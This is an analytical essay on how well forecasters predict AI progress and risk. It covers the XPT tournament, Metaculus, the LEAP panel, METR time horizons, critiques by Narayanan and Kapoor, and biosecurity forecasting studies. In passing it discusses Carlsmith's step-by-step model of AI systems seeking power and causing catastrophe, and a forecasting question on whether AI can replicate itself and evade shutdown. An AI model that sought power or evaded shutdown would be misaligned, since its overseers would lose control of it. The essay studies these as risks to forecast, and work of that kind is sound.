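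Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the third percentile of XPT participants. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the "no change" rule but not the rule that extended the trend.

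The experts could do better than the superforecasters on AI and still tie with them overall. Specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. The AI surprises were also a small part of the total. If we treat the four AI results as yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score would be 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, both much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. But the superforecasters would draw level overall if they scored only 0.03 better on each of the other 34 questions.

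The mechanical rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who expects nothing unusual will get most such questions right, whatever they think about 2100. That may be why accuracy has had no link to views on long-run risk. FRI's accuracy scores cover every subject, so they provide little evidence about whether people who foresaw the AI results were more worried about AI. Someone can also correctly expect rapid progress and still believe the resulting systems will be safe.

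More XPT questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but both groups expected a "no", so that result would hardly separate them. Other questions cover the date of the first advanced AI, US spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who work or seek work, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. The existing results cover at most three years. The 2030 results will let FRI test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views on extinction from those who forecast less well.

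### Metaculus's record on AI

Metaculus examined its own AI record in 2023, after a critic described its performance on yes-or-no questions as "near chance". On 64 such questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 and the Metaculus prediction had a score of 0.182. The critic's figure of 0.237 came from a smaller set of questions.

Metaculus argued that 0.207 is respectable if the questions were hard. A correct forecast of *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is worse than 0.207 whenever *p* is between about 30% and 70%. In Metaculus's simulations, even a perfectly calibrated community would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The community did better on 88 questions that asked for a date or quantity. Its error was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely.

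So the forecasts were informative, but the site did worse on AI than on other subjects. Its community score across all subjects was 0.127, according to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*. AI questions may be harder, or the users may understand AI less well, and we can't tell from these scores. The scores also predate most of the progress that surprised the XPT's forecasters.

### Forecasts for 2025

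AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, surveyed a very different group. The 421 respondents made forecasts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results. Most respondents were early in their careers. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

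| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
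| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents were close on most of the tests, but they expected about half the revenue that the companies reached and three times the actual level of public concern. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. OpenAI also raised its rating from "medium" to "high" for the danger that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The respondents had given this a 30% chance.

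This does not show that worried people forecast AI better than superforecasters, because the respondents looked only one year ahead and already knew how good recent models were, while the XPT's participants looked up to three years ahead and made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. A fairer comparison is between groups within the survey. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a year of results again did not show whose long-run view was better.

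### How views have moved since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now tracks opinion with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the wave of April and May 2026, which repeated a question from the first wave about AI's likely impact by 2040. Panelists answered on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and farming is a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them.

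The superforecasters also no longer expect powerful AI to arrive later than the experts do. Their median forecast for AGI was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that it exists. In the XPT, superforecasters had put advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, though that study used a different definition and different people.

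These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts saw an even chance of AGI by about 2057. In June 2026, Metaculus users' median date for the first general AI system, as the site defines it, was much earlier, at February 2033.

Superforecasters and experts can agree about AI progress and still disagree about its danger. In the same wave, 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The wave did not repeat the XPT's question about extinction, so it can't show whether the eightfold gap has narrowed.

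FRI corrected its description of one early LEAP result after readers pointed out an error. It had reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days and outperforms any software engineer. FRI had actually asked them to predict what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. An expected 23% of the panel is not a 23% chance of rapid progress, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is not a 55% chance of victory. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because forecasters estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

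### Forecasts for 2026

Several forecasts of AI agents' time horizons at the end of 2026 already look too low. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that an AI agent completes at a given success rate. Most of the tasks involve software.

When the LEAP wave opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. This was above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

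*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November. That figure is for 50% success on a new and harder set of tasks, so it does not directly settle the LEAP question. GPT-5's horizon in 2025 was 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, *tdko's Shortform*, 2025). Applying the same ratio to 27 hours would give a horizon of roughly five hours at 80% success, well above every group's median.

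Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the software forecasts "much too conservative". November's 27 hours is above Cotra's median but well within the range, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

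The fast growth in METR's time horizons is better established than the length of any particular horizon. For Opus 4.6, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

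LEAP's experts have been early to expect some results and late to expect others. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The experts were right to think this more likely than not, but the Navier–Stokes proof arrived in 2026, 14 years before the deadline they had considered.

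## Should AI risk research be guided by such forecasts?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments, at least, should not rely on forecasts of AI extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they call the XPT the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind, but say nobody should take its numbers too seriously. They argue, in part, that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason.

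The essay does not object to forecasting as academic work, and it says forecasting may help companies and other private decision-makers. A foundation that chooses which research to fund restricts nobody, so the argument about legitimacy hardly applies to it. But a bad estimate is just as bad when a foundation uses it, and most of the essay is about whether the estimates are any good.

### Precedents and theories

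Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, who make up a reference class. For AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is much help in predicting whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that how well a reference class fits is a matter of degree. Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no exact precedent, belongs to broader classes such as failed negotiations, but human extinction caused by AI is much less like any past event.

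They are right about the precedents, and the XPT fits their account, since its two groups agreed about asteroids and split over AI. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates for extinction by 2100 running from 0.25% to 12%. But a lack of precedents justifies a wide range of estimates rather than low ones, and a funder who sets the question aside is still acting as if the risk were small enough to ignore.

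A good theory can make up for missing precedents. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would ruin agriculture. AI development has no comparable theory, and the XPT's participants mostly gave informal arguments.

Some forecasters instead divide the catastrophe into steps. Hadshar cites an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the period to 2070:

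- a 65% chance that it becomes feasible to build advanced AI systems that make and carry out plans;
- an 80% chance of strong incentives to do so;
- a 40% chance that systems which do not seek power are much harder to build than ones which do but still look attractive to use;
- a 65% chance that some systems then seek power in ways that cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.

Each number assumes the steps before it, so their product, 13.5%, is the chance of all four. Every step is still a judgment, and nobody has tested the whole sequence. But someone who would change the 40% to 10% and accepts the other numbers gets 3.4%. That person and the original forecaster then know that they disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems, which researchers can study. Knowing this may be more useful for setting research priorities than either total.

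### Can anyone check the forecasts?

We may still trust forecasters who cannot explain their estimates if they have been right before. But testing forecasts of extinction this way would take far more cases than humanity has. Suppose the true chance of AI extinction this century is 3%, and we could watch many independent civilisations like ours. The chance of seeing no extinction in *n* of them is 0.97^*n*, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 99. If the true chance were the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, we would need to watch 787 civilisations.

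Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions would not show that a forecaster can estimate rare risks either. They consider two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other never goes below 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the more accurate one had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that exaggerating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

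That conclusion is too strong because it is based on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. In that case, luck in which events happen outweighs the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out. Let ε be the lowest probability the cautious forecaster gives. On questions about events rarer than ε, this forecaster's Brier score is worse by ε²/3 on average, and the variance of the difference is about ε³/3. To be 95% sure of ranking the two correctly, we need about 1.645² × 3/ε questions, or roughly 800 if ε = 1%. A test of that length is expensive but possible.

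FRI has started on something similar. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which people forecast rare events whose frequencies are known, such as deaths from lightning. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers. Such tests could show who exaggerates small risks in general, but not who is right about AI, and the forecasts scored so far show no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk.

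Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates of AI risk to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI. That rule is reasonable for judging a restriction, but a funder choosing between research projects needs to know whether estimates could be too low as well as too high.

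Some would choose the superforecasters if they had to trust one group, because past research found that domain experts predict less accurately. But the experts did better on the XPT's AI questions that have since been settled.

### The same people, a different format

In one experiment, members of the public cut their median forecast for AI extinction from 2% to one in 30 million after seeing examples of rare events, which makes such forecasts awkward to use in calculations. With a world population of 8 billion, 2% means 160 million expected deaths and one in 30 million means about 270.

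The public's median for extinction from all causes fell by an even larger factor, from 5% to one in 15 million. The median for AI extinction was about 40% of the all-causes median before the change and 50% after it. So the format changed the size of the estimates enormously but hardly changed their ratio. This is only weak evidence that comparisons between risks are more reliable than the estimates themselves, because people who picked the lowest option for every risk would also keep the ratio similar.

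Karger's advice is to add more uncertainty to any model that uses the forecasts.

Karger and the critics Narayanan and Kapoor all mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who claimed to be an optimist about AI and put the chance of doom at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows that people interpret the same number in wildly different ways. It is also a good reason to ask for numbers, because without one, Khan's listeners would probably have taken "optimist" to mean that she thought the risk was negligible.

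### What stated probabilities are good for

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that officials debating AI policy usually assume the risk is big enough to matter without saying how big they think it is. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, so anyone can see how expectations have changed and who was right. Karger wants a similar record for existential risk. Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, argued in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), that probabilities make it possible to track who predicts AI progress well and that they work alongside scenario planning.

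The two critics accept this for AI milestones, if the milestone is meaningful. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast of a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams. They thought that definition was too weak to matter for policy.

A commenter on their essay raised a problem that affects research priorities more directly. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a useful product. A forecaster who gives extinction a 0.38% chance may think that AI is naturally safe, or that it is dangerous but researchers will solve the problem in time. If the second view is right, cutting the research because the forecast is low would raise the risk above the forecast.

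Conditional forecasts deal with this by estimating the risk with and without a measure, or before and after an event. Researchers can also use them to decide what to monitor. One example is FRI's crux question about whether AI can replicate and evade shutdown, although participants expected the answer to resolve little of their disagreement.

### Would a different number change the decision?

Before and after the XPT, FRI asked all the participants to divide three resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 additional researchers, and a budget of $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Two groups answered each question twice, and AI received the largest share in 11 of the 12 sets of answers. The exception was the superforecasters' division of the $50 billion after the tournament, which put nuclear weapons first and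 AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total, but that AI was short of money at the time.

The groups therefore agreed on where the next dollar should go, even though their estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold. But they were dividing money only among catastrophic risks, so their answers do not show that either group would choose AI research over, for example, malaria treatment.

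Some of the skeptics in FRI's 2023 study also thought even small probabilities were serious. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one who said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. But the median skeptic's estimate was only 0.12%, and FRI did not ask the whole group which policies it would support.

Calculating expected deaths shows when the exact probability matters. The table assumes a world population of 8 billion and a research programme that costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk.

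| | Superforecasters (0.38%) | AI experts (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 30.4 million | 240 million |
| Expected deaths prevented | 304,000 | 2.4 million |
| Cost per death prevented | about $3,300 | about $420 |

A funder willing to pay $5,000 to prevent a death would support the programme on either figure. One who could prevent a death elsewhere for $1,000 would support it only on the experts' figure. The assumption about how much the programme reduces the risk matters even more. If it removed one ten-thousandth of the risk instead of one hundredth, the cost per death prevented would rise to about $330,000 or $42,000, depending on the forecast. Neither forecast helps determine which assumption is closer to the truth.

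The calculation also treats each group's median as the true probability, counts a death in 2090 the same as one today, and leaves out smaller catastrophes and everyone who might have been born later. Counting future generations could make the expected loss almost unlimited. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward justifies belief in God. They worry that a 1% risk to billions of lives would seem to justify stopping AI development.

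But a halt has huge drawbacks, and they think restrictions would probably increase the danger. A reader of their essay pointed out that if forecasts of AI risk are so unreliable, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make the risk worse. The case for a modest research budget does not depend on whether restrictions would increase the risk.

### Forecasts tied to capabilities and safeguards

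The Forecasting Research Institute asked narrower questions about biological risk in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). For this study, 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

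FRI also asked about a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out demanding virus work. The experts' median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic killing at least 100,000 people was 1.25% in that world, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove almost nine tenths of the added risk and prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. A government can compare that number with the cost of screening, which it cannot do with only a probability of extinction.

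The capability forecasts were badly wrong. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A second study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found the opposite error. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well.

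| Novices completing all the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, but the groups were so small that their lead over the experts could be chance. There were about five successes without AI and four with it, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. The models also dated from mid-2025. After the respondents saw these results, their median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

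The two studies raise doubts about the conditional forecasts. In the first, experts said that the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. AI passed it, but a new group of respondents still put the risk at 0.3% before they saw the trial's results. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were different people and the second used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. But when an event happens, people may raise their estimates less than they had predicted they would.

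The results also support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of benchmarks, because AI passed a difficult test years earlier than forecast without measurably helping novices in a laboratory. They propose forecasting and measuring what people can do with AI in practice, as this trial did. The forecasters expect more from later versions of the trial. If a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, Parry and colleagues' respondents would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. A biosecurity programme can therefore use the forecasts to choose which experiment to repeat, even if it doubts the exact figure.

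### Does resilience avoid forecasting?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight Institute, 2025) proposes organising policy around resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. It recommends four groups of measures to governments. The first protects democratic institutions such as a free press, the second builds up technical expertise and research on risks, and the third creates early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The paper calls these three groups "no regret" policies because they help however AI develops. The fourth group, which includes promoting open models, would help if AI remains an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

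They make their latest case for this approach in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026). They argue that restricting access gains little time because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. They want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of DNA orders. They admit that the transition will not be smooth and that restrictions may help in the short run. They think governments have underinvested in resilience because it requires new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

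Even if these measures help in every future, they cost money, so governments need to consider probabilities when choosing between them. A government that spends money on hospital computers cannot spend the same money on DNA screening, so it has to judge which failure is more likely, how much harm each would do and how well each defence would work. Someone also has to decide what early warning systems should watch for.

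The resilience programme also includes forecasts that open models will stay close behind private ones and that defenders will gain at least as much from AI as attackers. It recommends the fourth group of measures, "cautiously", on the grounds that uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely. Someone who agreed with the XPT's experts might consider that risk higher and therefore reject open models.

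*Radical Optionality* proposes that governments keep their options open. It explicitly assumes a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will transform the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Much rougher estimates can still be enough to plan for resilience. A city can see that its hospitals need backups without knowing whether the chance of a cyberattack on them is 5% or 10%. Resilience is also less vulnerable to wrong forecasts. A government that introduced DNA screening early would have been ready whatever the date, while one that put it off until 2030 because virologists expected to stay ahead of AI until then would have been unprepared in 2025.

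The two approaches also agree on screening. FRI's respondents thought it would reduce the risk, and Kapoor and Narayanan recommend it without any forecast. The two approaches disagree about access to models. FRI's respondents also saw benefits in requiring advanced models to stay private, the kind of restriction Kapoor and Narayanan oppose.

### Is the forecasting worth its cost?

A former top-ranked user of the prediction market Manifold argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026) that effective altruists had put nearly $100 million into forecasting with no tangible gains. The critic wrote that money for malaria prevention has saved a measurable number of lives, while forecasting mostly makes people feel useful.

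Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026) that FRI had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US security officials, but could not share the details. Outsiders cannot check this claim, and even if FRI did have this influence, it may not have been beneficial. One commenter suspected that the superforecasters' low estimates had made the companies' policies worse. Rosenberg answered that the work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and experts tend to agree.

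Rosenberg also gave an example that others can check. XPT participants had predicted that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks, and progress on those benchmarks explained little of their disagreement about AI's impact. This helped persuade Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, to invite proposals for better tests. In this case, forecasts about the next few years and about what would change people's minds guided research, while the probability of extinction played little part.

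Rosenberg is disappointed by how often experts and superforecasters underestimate AI's capabilities, and thinks forecasts work best alongside detailed research that explains the mechanisms and arguments behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side of the debate, have moved some way towards this position. In their Knight Institute essay, they call for more studies of how people actually misuse AI, and for adversarial collaborations between researchers with different worldviews, the format FRI used in 2023.
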